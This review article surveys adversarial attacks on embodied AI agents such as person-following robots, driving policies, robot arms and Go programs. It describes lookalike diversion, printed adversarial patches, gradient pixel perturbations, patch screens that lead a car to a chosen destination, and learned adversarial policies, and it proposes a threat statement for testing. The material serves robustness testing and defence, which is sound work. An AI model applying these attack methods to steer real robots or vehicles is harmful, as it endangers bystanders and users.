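# Adversaries that steer where embodied agents look and move

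## How an agent that moves its own camera can be steered

A person-following robot keeps one chosen person in view of its camera and moves to stay a short distance behind. Researchers call the task active visual tracking, or embodied visual tracking when the robot gets a description of its target in words. The robot usually relies on its own camera's images, with no map marking the target. Those images depend on which way the robot last turned and how far it last moved, so a mistake about who the target is changes where the robot goes and then what it can see.

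In *USS*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot follow one of two people who wore black tops and differed only in their trousers. The robot succeeded in 9 of 20 trials when given a written description that fitted only the right person, and in 18 of 20 when the operator drew a box around that person in the first image and the robot used a network trained for boxes instead of text. A trial counted as a failure if the robot switched to the other person, or if it turned away and then either lost the target for more than five seconds or never recovered its heading. The paper does not report how many failures were of each kind. Nobody in the trials was trying to mislead the robot; the second person was a distractor, meaning an object or person that the robot may mistake for the target or that may hide it.

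Now suppose the second person wants the robot to come along. That person is then an opponent, which means anyone or anything that acts or alters the scene to influence the robot, and the robot is the victim. Steering means making the victim look or move where the opponent wants, such as getting it to follow the lookalike out of the building. A robot that loses its target and stops has failed without being steered, so a low success rate alone is not evidence of steering. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *TRACE* that their own tracker mostly fails by dropping the target early and never finding it again, and less often by following the wrong person.

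### The loop from image to movement to next image

At each step the robot takes an image, computes a movement and carries it out, which shifts the camera for the next image. *UnrealZoo* (2024), a collection of simulated worlds for such agents, includes a prompt that describes this effect to a language-model tracker: when the robot turns left, the target moves toward the right side of the next frame.

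Most tracking research has been about passive trackers, which are programs that mark a target in each video frame but do not move the camera. In *Active Visual Perception*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) define perception as active when the system picks an action partly for the visual evidence it should bring, and then uses that evidence in a later decision. By this definition, a camera that sweeps a fixed arc is not active, even though its images change.

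An agent that mistakes a lookalike for its target can lose the target sooner if it also controls the camera. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view, 30 degrees to either side of its centre line. The target and the lookalike start together at the centre and move apart, the target 5 degrees to the left per step and the lookalike 5 degrees to the right. If the camera stays still, the target reaches the left edge of the view after six steps. If the camera turns 5 degrees to the right per step to keep the lookalike centred, the target moves 10 degrees further from the centre each step and reaches the edge after three.

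| Steps | Target's angle from centre, still camera | Target's angle from centre, camera following the lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | 10° |
| 2 | 10° | 20° |
| 3 | 15° | 30° (edge of view) |
| 4 | 20° | 40° (out of view) |
| 6 | 30° (edge of view) | 60° (out of view) |

The same mistake does much less harm in a recorded video, because it cannot change the footage. When a passive tracker puts its box on the wrong person, the software's internal memory may carry the error forward, but the box can jump back for as long as the true target stays in the footage. A test on fixed images or video is an open-loop test. A wrong box can push the target out of view only in a closed-loop test, where the victim's movements change what it sees next. In *End-to-end Active Object Tracking via Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2017) were limited to an open-loop test when they tried a tracker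 from a simulator on real footage, because they could not control the camera in recorded clips. They fed in the clips frame by frame and checked only whether the output pointed the right way.

*VLX-Go* (Lee, Ying and Zhao, 2026) runs its simulated robot at ten decisions a second. At that rate, the target would be gone from view in three steps, or about a third of a second. Five degrees per step is about how fast a person crosses the view when walking at ordinary speed a metre and a half from the camera.

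The example leaves out some things that help the victim, such as a wider view and memory. With a 120-degree view, the three steps become six. When Xie and colleagues removed the memory of recent frames from a simulated version of their tracker, its success rate with distractors fell from 83.6% to 72.2%. In one of Luo and colleagues' simulated runs, which had no lookalike, the target turned sharply right and vanished, and the tracker kept turning right until it had the target back in view some forty frames later. A victim that follows a lookalike, however, has a person in the middle of its image at the right distance, so nothing prompts it to search. In *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2021) report that in their simulated rooms, the true target hardly ever comes back into view once the robot goes after the false one.

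### From a box to a turn

The conventional design is the two-stage tracker, a passive tracker whose output box goes to a separate motion controller. Luo and colleagues built one for comparison and give its controller in full. It tries to hold the box at the centre of the image and to keep it at 20% of the image's area. For an image of width W and height H, and a box with its centre at horizontal position x, width w and height h, the two main errors are:

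turning error = x − W/2

distance error = 0.2 × W × H − w × h

The robot turns right when the turning error is positive and left when it is negative. It speeds up when the distance error is positive, which means the box is too small, and slows down when that error is negative. Larger errors give stronger commands. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the box should cover 61,440 pixels. If it covers 30,000 and is at x = 480, the turning error is +160 and the distance error is +31,440, so the robot turns right and speeds up.

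The controller follows whatever box it gets, whether or not the box contains a person, so anyone who can shift or resize the box can move the robot. *Hierarchical Instruction-aware Embodied Visual Tracking* (2025) puts the same rule in words, as instructions to a language model: turn toward the side the box is on, and treat a smaller box as a more distant target. An object that shrinks the box therefore makes the robot move closer, which is how a patterned umbrella can draw in a following drone.

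Luo and colleagues attached their controller to four passive trackers of the time and ran them in a simulated maze, where they lasted between 228 and 743 steps on average in episodes of up to 3,000. The moving camera was part of the problem. Meanshift, for example, worked well while the view stayed still between frames but soon lost the target when the view moved. Passive trackers have since improved. Zhong and colleagues paired a similar controller with a newer one, DiMP, which followed the target through every test episode in a simple room without distractors.

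### One network from image to action

Luo and colleagues themselves proposed an end-to-end tracker, a single trained network that turns camera images directly into movement. It takes an 84-by-84-pixel colour image and outputs one of six actions, such as turning left or moving forward. It lasted 2,959 steps in the same maze. *End-to-end Active Object Tracking and Its Real-world Deployment via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the approach to a real robot.

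A network of this kind is a policy: a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for whatever the agent observes. Luo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which is systematic trial and error. After each action the simulator returns a reward, a number for how well that step went, and training adjusts the network so that it collects more reward over time. Their reward was

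r = A − ( √(x² + (y − d)²) / c + λ|a| )

where x and y give the target's position to the side of the tracker and in front of it, d is the desired distance, a is the target's rotation relative to the tracker, and A, c and λ are constants. The reward is highest when the target stands straight ahead at distance d and faces the same way as the tracker.

The simulator computes the reward from the target's true position, which the network never receives. The network learns to follow whatever in the image goes along with high reward. If only the target moves during training, following anything that moves brings as much reward as following the target. Zhong and colleagues saw this effect in AD-VAT, a later end-to-end tracker, which tended to follow moving objects without distinguishing the target. Luo and colleagues had tested their tracker for distraction by placing an identical monster close to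 the target's path, which lowered the total reward only from about 2,550 to 2,310. But the monster stood still, so the test could not have exposed a habit of following motion.

### Models that take an instruction

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, whose developers took a network already trained on web images and text and trained it further to output robot actions as if they were words. Some of these models are a single network, while others combine a slow part that reasons with a fast part that produces the movements.

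*ReferTrack* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracker of this type. A detector draws a numbered box around every pedestrian in the image. The model reads the description, the recent frames and the numbered list, and outputs the number of one box or a marker for "not present". It then uses that choice to output a short series of positions and headings for the robot to move through. The chosen box goes into a memory that the model reads at the next step. A wrong choice can therefore affect later steps through both the camera's view and the memory. Ye and colleagues put occasional wrong entries into the memory during training to prepare the model for such errors.

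Ye and colleagues tested ReferTrack on EVT-Bench, a simulated test set for following people. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026) defines success as ending the episode facing the target from 1 to 3 metres away. *TrackVLA* (2025) introduced the test set along with a tracker that succeeded in 85.1% of episodes with one person in the scene and 57.6% with distractors. ReferTrack reaches 73.3% with distractors. This rose to 81.5% when Ye and colleagues supplied the target's true bounding box at every step, and a scripted expert with access to everyone's position reaches 85.1%. Most of the gap between ReferTrack and the expert therefore comes from identifying whom to follow, and much less from planning the movement. This helps an adversary, who can use a lookalike to make the tracker misidentify its target.

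Many of these trackers learn mainly by imitation learning, copying an expert's recorded actions. Experts rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few cases where the target is half out of the frame or the robot has fallen behind. Lee and colleagues point out that small errors lead the robot into those situations, where it has had little to copy. An opponent may not need a strange image if it can lead the victim off the expert's path and let the victim's own errors take it further.

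The usual remedy is to let the learner act while the expert labels each situation with the right action. When Lee and colleagues did this, their scripted expert had access to everyone's position, so it kept commanding pursuit of people who were not in the image. The network learned to accelerate without visual evidence, and collisions rose sharply. After they filtered out these labels, success with distractors rose from 55.8% to 58.2%. That gain is small, given that about 23% of episodes changed outcome when they re-evaluated an unchanged model.

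### Searching instead of following

Those labels were a problem because of partial observation. The agent sees only part of the world at any moment and has to act on that part and on what it remembers. This matters even more when the agent has not yet seen its target. In object-goal navigation, the agent has to find a named kind of object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar building and stop near it. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) describes the task as gathering information about the scene step by step, with stopping as one of the available actions. In vision-and-language navigation, the agent follows directions in ordinary language to a place.

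The rules in *FOM-Nav* (2025) are typical. At each step, the agent moves forward 25 cm, turns 30 degrees or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 1 metre of the right kind of object, with the object visible, inside 500 steps. A wrong turn uses up steps rather than pushing the goal out of view, because the agent usually has not seen the goal yet. A 10-metre detour takes 40 steps out, 6 to turn around and 40 back, about a sixth of the limit.

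Recognising the goal turns out to be harder than reaching it. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined how one network, trained by imitation, searched for kinds of object that had never been its goal in training. The network came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it walked past without stopping. Success rose to 89% when the network was given correct text at each step about which objects were in view and how far away the goal was. An opponent exploits the same weakness in recognising the goal by placing a lure (an object, texture or sign that draws such an agent to the wrong place).

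Some robots use separate policies for looking and acting. In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) mounted a swivelling camera beside a robot arm. The arm learned by imitating human demonstrations, and the camera learned by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the arm's predicted movements were closer to the demonstration. Anything that draws the camera's gaze therefore also determines what visual information the arm's policy receives.

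### How an opponent can search for a weakness

One way is to treat the encounter as a game between several agents in a shared world, each with its own policy and a reward that depends on what all of them do. In Zhong and colleagues' version, the tracker earns more the closer the target is to its proper place in front of the camera, and the target's reward is the exact negative of the tracker's. If the tester then freezes the tracker and keeps training the target, perhaps with distractors that cooperate with it, the target and any distractors learn to move in ways that make this particular tracker fail. The learned behavior is an adversarial policy, which affects the tracker only through what the tracker observes.

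The other way to steer the agent is to use the victim's own network. A network is a long formula whose inputs are pixel values, and calculus gives its gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Luo and colleagues computed the gradient to see which parts of the image most influenced the chosen action, and found that the pixels on the target had the most influence. An opponent can use the same numbers to change every pixel slightly in the direction that favours "turn right", recompute the gradient, and repeat. Luo and colleagues' network takes 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers per image, so many changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a different action.

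Outside a simulator, the opponent can rarely edit the camera's image and usually has to put something in front of the lens, such as an adversarial patch (a visible pattern computed to change the network's output). The loop then also makes the attack harder, because each movement the pattern causes changes its angle and size in the image, and the pattern must still work in the frames that follow.

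## Stating what the opponent can do and wants

A claim that a robot "cannot be steered" means little without a description of the opponent, because a robot that ignores a printed patch may still follow a lookalike through the wrong door. Security researchers therefore write a threat model, or threat statement, before the test. It specifies the channel through which the opponent acts, what the opponent knows about the victim, what limits the opponent, and what the opponent wants. Writing it first matters because a tester who hoped to lead a robot to a particular door, but only confused it, will be tempted to call confusion the goal afterwards.

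### The channel

An opponent can move a body in the scene, change how something looks, place an object or sign, or alter pixels inside the system after the camera captures them. Some opponents combine these, such as Zhong and colleagues' distractors, which use their appearance and also choose where to walk.

Altering pixels gives the opponent the finest control but is the least realistic method. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* that it requires access to the agent's perception software throughout the attack. An opponent with that much access could often command the motors directly. Results from pixel attacks show that a network has a weakness, but not that a passer-by could exploit it.

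Signs and adversarial patches are both printed matter in front of a camera, but *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates them by which part of the system fails first. In command hijacking, the robot reads a sign correctly but wrongly treats it as an order. An adversarial patch corrupts the image, so the robot misperceives the scene. Better vision helps against the patch but not the sign. To resist the sign, the robot needs a rule about whose words count as orders.

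### What the opponent knows

A white-box opponent has the victim's network and its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. An opponent without them can query the victim repeatedly and watch how it responds. Each query to a real robot requires an encounter with it, so the statement should give the number of queries. The remaining option is transfer, in which the opponent computes an attack on a different network and hopes it also works on the victim.

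In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much this loss of knowledge weakens attacks on neural networks trained to play four Atari games. Attacks were strongest when computed on the victim's own network, weaker when computed on a network from another run of the same training method, and weakest when the training method also differed. Even the weakest attacks significantly lowered the score in most games.

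Labels such as "black-box" and "white-box" are unreliable. Huang and colleagues' "black-box" opponent has no access to the victim's network but does have the simulator used to train it. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "graybox" for an opponent who has the victim's weights, while Liu and colleagues would call the same opponent white-box. It is safer to list what the opponent can access. *Beyond Crash* also does this, stating that the opponent may have the model's weights but never its live outputs or planned route.

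The description of the opponent should also cover what it knows during the encounter. The escaping target in *AD-VAT* receives the tracker's image and action as it moves, which no pedestrian could see. Other studies give the opponent future frames. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) criticises the common practice of computing a patch from every frame of a run in advance. In a closed loop, those frames depend on what the patch makes the victim do.

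### What limits the opponent

The opponent's limits cover what is physically possible, what an attack costs and how much attention it attracts. An attack can satisfy one limit and still be constrained by another. In many of their tests, Huang and colleagues cut the victim's score by half or more while changing no pixel by more than a thousandth of the brightness range. Nobody could notice such a change, but ordinary image files could not store it because their 256 brightness levels are too coarse, so the attack works only from inside the system.

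Physical patterns have to be much bolder. Buddareddygari and colleagues let theirs change by up to 90% of the brightness range, which would suit a billboard but be too conspicuous for a covert attack, and the attack weakened when part of the pattern left the victim's view. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) uses patches that cover a quarter of the image, more than the 20% that Luo and colleagues' controller allows the target itself to fill. In Sun and colleagues' attack, the opponent has to drive a car with a large screen on the back ahead of the victim for the whole journey.

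An opponent who only walks is limited by speed and by what contact is allowed, and these limits should be judged against the victim's own. The person-following models tested in *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) turn at most 9 degrees per step. A person 1.5 metres away who moves sideways by more than about 24 centimetres per step will outpace that turn, regardless of how the network processes the image.

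### Three grades of control

The lowest grade is failure, where the victim does not complete its task, for whatever reason. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a single fixed patch that only has to stop a robot from finishing a manipulation task and does not have to put it in a pose the opponent chose. In diversion, the victim goes after something else, such as a lookalike. In leading, it arrives at a place or moves along a path that the opponent chose in advance. The grades rank how much control the opponent has, so a higher grade does not always mean more harm. A robot that fails by driving into someone does more damage than one that is only led to the wrong exit.

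Leading is the hardest to achieve by luck. Suppose a hall has five doors and the robot should leave by one of them. A robot that has lost its target and picks a door at random will leave by a wrong one four times in five, but by the opponent's chosen door only once in five. The one-in-five figure holds only if the opponent names the door before the trial and varies the choice between trials. If the opponent always chooses the left-hand door, a robot that drifts left whenever it loses its target will appear to have been led.

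### From the enchanting attack to a hijacked car

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues introduced the idea of leading a trained network, which they called the enchanting attack. The opponent picks a future state of a video game and tries to bring the player to it in a set number of steps. It trains a second network to predict the screen after any sequence of actions. It then samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted endings are closest to the chosen state, and samples again around those. Once the search settles on a plan, the opponent alters the current screen's pixels to make the player take the plan's first action. It then makes a new plan from the resulting screen, so the attack can still succeed after a failed step.

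For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of trials in three of five Atari games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where randomly appearing enemies made the screen hard to predict. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the player would have come equally close to the chosen state without the attack, so some successes on targets only a few steps away may be due to chance.

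In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) had the opponent choose how the victim behaves rather than which state it reaches. They trained a "deceptive policy" to collect as little reward as possible, then altered the victim's images so that it imitated that policy. The opponent steers the victim's behavior, but only to make it perform badly.

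Buddareddygari and colleagues applied the idea to an object fixed to the ground beside a simulated racetrack instead of inside the victim's software. Their method computes one pattern for the whole attack. At each of 25 steps, it works out where the object will appear in the image, what the car will do, and what the next image will be, and it adjusts the pattern to bring the car closer to the chosen end state. The car reached the chosen location in all three scenarios, though not quite at the chosen angle, and random patterns in the same spot had little effect. The opponent had full knowledge of the car's network. The car also saw the track from above, and the object stayed in view throughout, which a forward-facing camera would not guarantee.

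A fixed pattern cannot respond if the victim behaves unexpectedly. Sun and colleagues let the opponent respond by computing a bank of patches in advance, each meant to produce a particular turn, and showing them on a screen on the car in front. A rear-facing camera watches the victim, and if the victim turns less sharply than planned, the screen switches to a patch that produces a stronger turn. In simulation, the victim reached the opponent's destination on 34 of 39 routes, and the attack also worked on a small physical car. Judging the simulation result requires knowing how often the victim follows the same car with its screen blank. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* applies the same principle to robot policies, with the opponent choosing a new patch each time the robot replans. It argues that the opponent can then correct any drift and reach any target, provided that the set of patches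 is rich enough, and the argument depends mostly on that condition.

These results show that an adversary can lead game-playing agents, simulated cars and some robot policies. A person-following robot differs from these victims because it goes wherever its target goes. *FlyTrap* (2025), which uses an umbrella to attract drones, is the closest result for robots that follow a target.

### Hard cases

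Some encounters do not clearly fit the definition of steering. Many become clearer with a reference follower, a scripted controller that knows everyone's true position and has the same speed and turning limits as the victim.

A target can escape simply by outrunning the camera. In *Enhancing Continuous Control of Mobile Robots for End-to-End Visual Active Tracking* (2020), the trackers can turn no faster than 8 degrees per second, and one of the test targets has learned to evade them. If the reference follower also loses such a target, the motors are the limit. The opponent has exploited how the victim sees or decides if the reference keeps up and the victim does not. Even then, the victim has only failed at its task unless it also goes where the opponent wanted.

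A crowd can confuse a person-following robot even when no opponent is present. *ABot-N1* (2026) describes a robot that succeeds in 90.1% of simulated episodes with a single person and in 70.0% of those where other people often hide the target. Liu and colleagues class accidental failures as safety problems and deliberate ones as security problems, even when the physical outcome is identical. An accidental crowd therefore does not count as steering, but it provides the baseline failure rate that an opponent has to exceed. A lookalike who draws the robot away in 30% of trials has not shown an ability to steer it if an equally similar stranger, with no intent to mislead it, does so just as often.

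Someone who stands in a corridor can make the robot take another route, but the reference follower would take the same detour, so this shows only that the person controls the corridor. Someone who blocks the robot's view of its target acts through what the robot observes, so the result does count, either as failure or as diversion depending on what the robot does next.

An opponent that pushes the robot can turn it without manipulating what it observes, and this is very effective. Zlotnikov and colleagues simulated bumps that turned a robot following a target until the target was up to 30 degrees outside its view. The strongest sudden bumps reduced three models' success by 81% to 95% compared with undisturbed runs. After suddenly losing the target, the models turned back towards it barely more often than chance. A test that allows contact will mostly measure the effect of contact, so the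 statement of what the opponent can do should either forbid contact or require a separate test for it.

In the last case, the opponent steers where a network "looks". Many vision-language-action models compute attention weights, which set how much each part of the image contributes to the next action. The weights add up to one, so putting more weight on a patch leaves less for everything else, including the object the robot should grasp. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, computed printable patches that attract this attention and tested them on robot arms. The opponent had white-box access to the models, the printed patches measured from 5 to 20 centimetres across, and the computation allowed for rotation and changes of size. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 23.2% of episodes without a patch, 49.5% with a random one and 100% with the computed one. For π0, another model, the figures were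 14.5%, 19.2% and 62.6%. Capturing attention did more damage than scrambling the image features and their match to the instruction, which suggests that attention is a cause of the failures.

Yin and Zhang's attack is still not steering. It works through the network's internals to make the arm fail its task, whereas steering would make the arm reach for the patch or for a spot the opponent had specified. The physical arm had one camera fixed to its base and another on its wrist, but they measured only whether the arm finished its task, not where the arm or the wrist camera went. They also trained a defended version of OpenVLA to attend to the same places in patched images as the original model does in clean ones. This lowered the failure rate to 25.9%, even against patches recomputed for the defended network. On the physical arm, the task success rate under attack rose from 23.0% to 67.4%.

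### Which combinations researchers have studied

Liu and colleagues surveyed 58 attacks on robots and other embodied agents up to August 2026. Each attack could count under several entry points. Half involve cameras and other sensors, and half involve the interface that turns decisions into actions. Ten use signs, labels or other scene content that the robot reads correctly. Four target the robot's record of the world, such as its own position or the layout of objects. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure research interest rather than danger.

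*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception. Twenty are white-box. Thirteen target object detectors and seven target trackers, and only two of those seven are physical attacks. The paper lists trackers as single-object or multi-object, with no category for trackers that move their own camera. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) calls research on attacks against navigating agents "relatively limited". Its table of physical attacks contains patches, textures and light, but no opponent who acts by moving. Liu and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for such an opponent either, because a person walking past the camera is neither a corrupted image nor an instruction. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, records how inconspicuous each attack is and how much access it needs, so its coding is a useful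 checklist for the opponent's knowledge and limits.

| Work | Channel | Opponent's knowledge | Victim | Control shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Pixels inside the system | Victim's network, learned screen predictor | Game player | Leading |
| Buddareddygari and colleagues | Pattern on a fixed object | Victim's network, learned model of the track | Simulated car | Leading |
| Sun and colleagues | Changing patches on a car ahead | Victim's weights or a substitute model | Simulated and small physical cars | Leading |
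| Yin and Zhang | Printed patch | Victim's network | Robot arm | Failure |
| Zhong and colleagues | Moving bodies | Repeated practice against the tracker | Simulated tracker | Failure, sometimes by diversion |

The table omits the attack to which a person-following robot is most exposed. Someone who knows nothing about the network and uses no printed pattern might lead the robot to a chosen place just by walking there.

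### A threat statement for a person-following robot

The statement below is for that case, in a hall with several exits. It forbids contact but requires collisions to be recorded, because a more persistent follower can be more dangerous. When Lyu and colleagues trained their tracker to keep following its target, both success and collisions among distractors rose, since some episodes that used to end in a lost target now ended in contact.

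| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Victim | A robot that follows one person from a written description, using its own camera. Its software stays the same throughout the test. |
| Channel | One other person walks in the hall, wearing ordinary clothes that fit the description. No patterns, signs or access to the robot's software. |
| Knowledge | The opponent has watched the robot for an hour and had 20 practice runs. The opponent does not know the network and cannot see the robot's camera image or its commands. |
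| Limits | Walking pace, below the robot's top speed. No touching the robot or standing in its path. Nothing that a bystander would find odd. |
| Goal | Leading: the robot stops within 2 metres of an exit drawn by lot before each trial, while its real target leaves by another. |
| Lesser outcomes | Diversion if the robot follows the opponent but does not reach the chosen exit. Failure if it loses its target and follows nobody. |
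| Comparison | The same number of trials with a person in the same clothes who does not know about the test. |
| Exclusions | Routes on which the reference follower also loses the target. |
| Separate record | Every collision, whatever the outcome of the trial. |

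## Testing with a learned opponent that exploits the victim's observations

A threat statement limits what the opponent may do but doesn't specify how the opponent should do it. Someone who wants a robot to follow them to the wrong exit could walk close beside the real target, cross in front of it, wait at a corner, or try something no tester would think of. Even if the robot ignores the few plausible routes a tester tries, another route may still work. Researchers therefore train an opponent in simulation, against the agent under test, to search for behavior that works.

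### Freezing the victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the method for two players in a shared simulated world. At each step the world is in some state s, which covers the position and speed of everything in it. The opponent takes an action a, the victim takes an action v, and the simulator draws the next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, v). If both players kept learning, the opponent would be chasing a victim whose habits kept changing. The tester therefore freezes the victim. Its network no longer changes, and it goes on acting by its policy π, which gives the probability π(v | s) of each action v in state s. For the opponent, the victim is now one more part of the world that reacts in a regular way, like an automatic door. The opponent's own transition probabilities are

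T_opp(s′ | s, a) = Σ_v π(v | s) × T(s′ | s, a, v)

where the sum runs over every action the victim might take.

Suppose that when the opponent steps to the left, a person-following robot turns left with probability 0.8 and otherwise holds still. The robot loses sight of its target half the time when it turns and one time in ten when it holds still. The opponent's step therefore makes the robot lose its target with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The opponent can learn this rate by trying the step many times, without knowing the 0.8 or anything else about the robot's network.

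What remains is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The opponent looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

as large as possible. R rewards the victim's failure, and γ is a number just below 1 (0.99 in Gleave and colleagues' experiments) that makes early rewards count slightly more than late ones. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do. Gleave and colleagues used PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, which improves a policy in small, cautious steps.

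Freezing the victim is realistic as well as convenient, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then deploy it unchanged. In the equation, the victim's action depends only on s, so s has to include whatever the victim remembers and, for a robot with a camera, which way the camera points.

The choice of R determines which grade of control the test can reveal. An opponent rewarded when the victim fails will learn to cause failure by whatever means is easiest. Testing for leading would require telling the opponent which exit was drawn for that trial and rewarding it only when the victim arrives there. None of the experiments below did this.

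### Opponents that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues trained new opponents to attack simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which each robot practises against earlier versions of its opponent. The robots had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. The new opponents trained for 20 million steps each, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of each game. Training one opponent took about eight hours on four processor cores.

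In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The blocker trained through self-play stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the learned opponent stopped it in 86%. The learned opponent never stood up. It dropped into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. The learned opponent did not stand up in a penalty shootout either.

Sumo is harder to win this way because a wrestler that falls has lost, so the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but against two other victims the kneeling opponent won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did badly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies instead of humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the opponent controlling less of the information the victim receives.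 The victim receives 15 numbers describing a four-legged opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But a four-legged robot is also much harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently strange opponent would have the same effect by running the victims against one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and in You Shall Not Pass, so strangeness alone does not explain the learned opponent's results in those games. In the penalty shootout these two won 30% to 50%, which makes the learned opponent's success in that game less impressive.

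### Hiding the opponent from the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether their opponent, a blocker that won 86% of games, was simply playing well. Training an opponent for long enough should produce a strong one, but this explanation seems unlikely for a blocker that lies on the floor. They "masked" the victim by replacing the opponent's position, in the victim's input only, with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The opponent's body stayed where it was and could still get in the way.

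| Blocker | Blocker's wins, normal runner | Blocker's wins, masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| From self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Learned opponent | 86% | 1% |

Masking hurts the runner against the ordinary blocker, as expected, because the runner cannot see whom to dodge. Against the learned opponent, the masked runner goes from almost always losing to almost always winning. An opponent that won by blocking well would also have gained from the mask, so this one had been winning only through what the runner saw. The result against the ordinary blocker (top row) rules out the possibility that masking makes the runner better in general.

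A tester can run the same comparison on a person-following robot in a simulator by leaving the opponent out of the rendered image while keeping its body in the room. If the opponent is standing in front of the target, however, removing it from the image also uncovers the target, and the robot may recover for that reason alone. It would help to run a third condition that replaces the opponent with a plain grey shape of the same size. If the robot still fails, the opponent was working by blocking the view, whereas a recovery means that the opponent's appearance caused the failure.

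Gleave and colleagues also recorded a victim's activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output) while it played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. They then used the model to measure how probable the victim's activations were against other opponents. The learned opponent produced the least probable activations, but the randomly moving opponent produced activations almost as improbable, and it hardly ever won outside the shootout. Unusual activations may therefore be useful as a warning, but they do not explain why the learned opponent wins.

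### A robot that stops because someone loiters

Humanoid robots have complicated bodies and fall over easily, so simpler agents may not share their vulnerability to such opponents. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) examines about as simple a case as possible, in which a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walks about on the far side of a road that neither can cross, so the human cannot touch the robot or affect its task. Instead of camera images, the robot receives the full state as a dozen exact numbers: the positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent is holding.

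The robot earns 1 point for picking up each of two boxes and 2 for delivering it, and loses 0.005 per step for up to 500 steps, so a perfect score is just under 6. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, and all five scored close to the maximum. They then fixed each robot's policy and trained three opponents to control the human against it. In the worst case, the robot's average score fell by 126%, to below zero, because the time penalty can reach 2.5 points. Typically, the human loitered in a small area near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

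The opponents also worked against robots they had not been trained against. One robot lost 6.05 points to an opponent trained against a different robot, and another did worse against such an opponent than against the one trained against it. Keeping a network private therefore protects a developer less, at least when an outsider can train a similar robot in the same way.

The robots had not learned to ignore the human, even though it has no bearing on the task. The connections from the human's position into the network stayed well above zero. In training, the human picked a new random direction at every step and mostly stayed near where it began, so the robots had seldom seen it near the edge. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, which covered far more of the map. Those robots averaged at least 5.27 points against every opponent.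 Lim and Soh do not make clear whether they retrained the opponents against the new robots, and the Go results below show how much that matters. Still, better coverage takes little effort, and a developer of a following robot could achieve it by training with bystanders who go everywhere bystanders can go.

### Beating Go programs that beat everyone else

All the victims so far were mediocre, so a highly capable agent might not have the same weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo also learns by self-play, and it searches ahead before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

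Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an opponent on games against it. They also had the opponent search ahead, using a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires being able to run the network, but not to read its parameters. An untrained opponent would learn nothing useful from losing every game to the strongest KataGo, so it starts against early, weak versions and moves on to stronger ones as it improves.

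Wang and colleagues' first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass when the scoring rules favoured the opponent. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule against early passing, and the same opponent then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another opponent, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. This opponent used about 14% of KataGo's training computation and won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond human strength. It still won 72% at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often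 until one move before.

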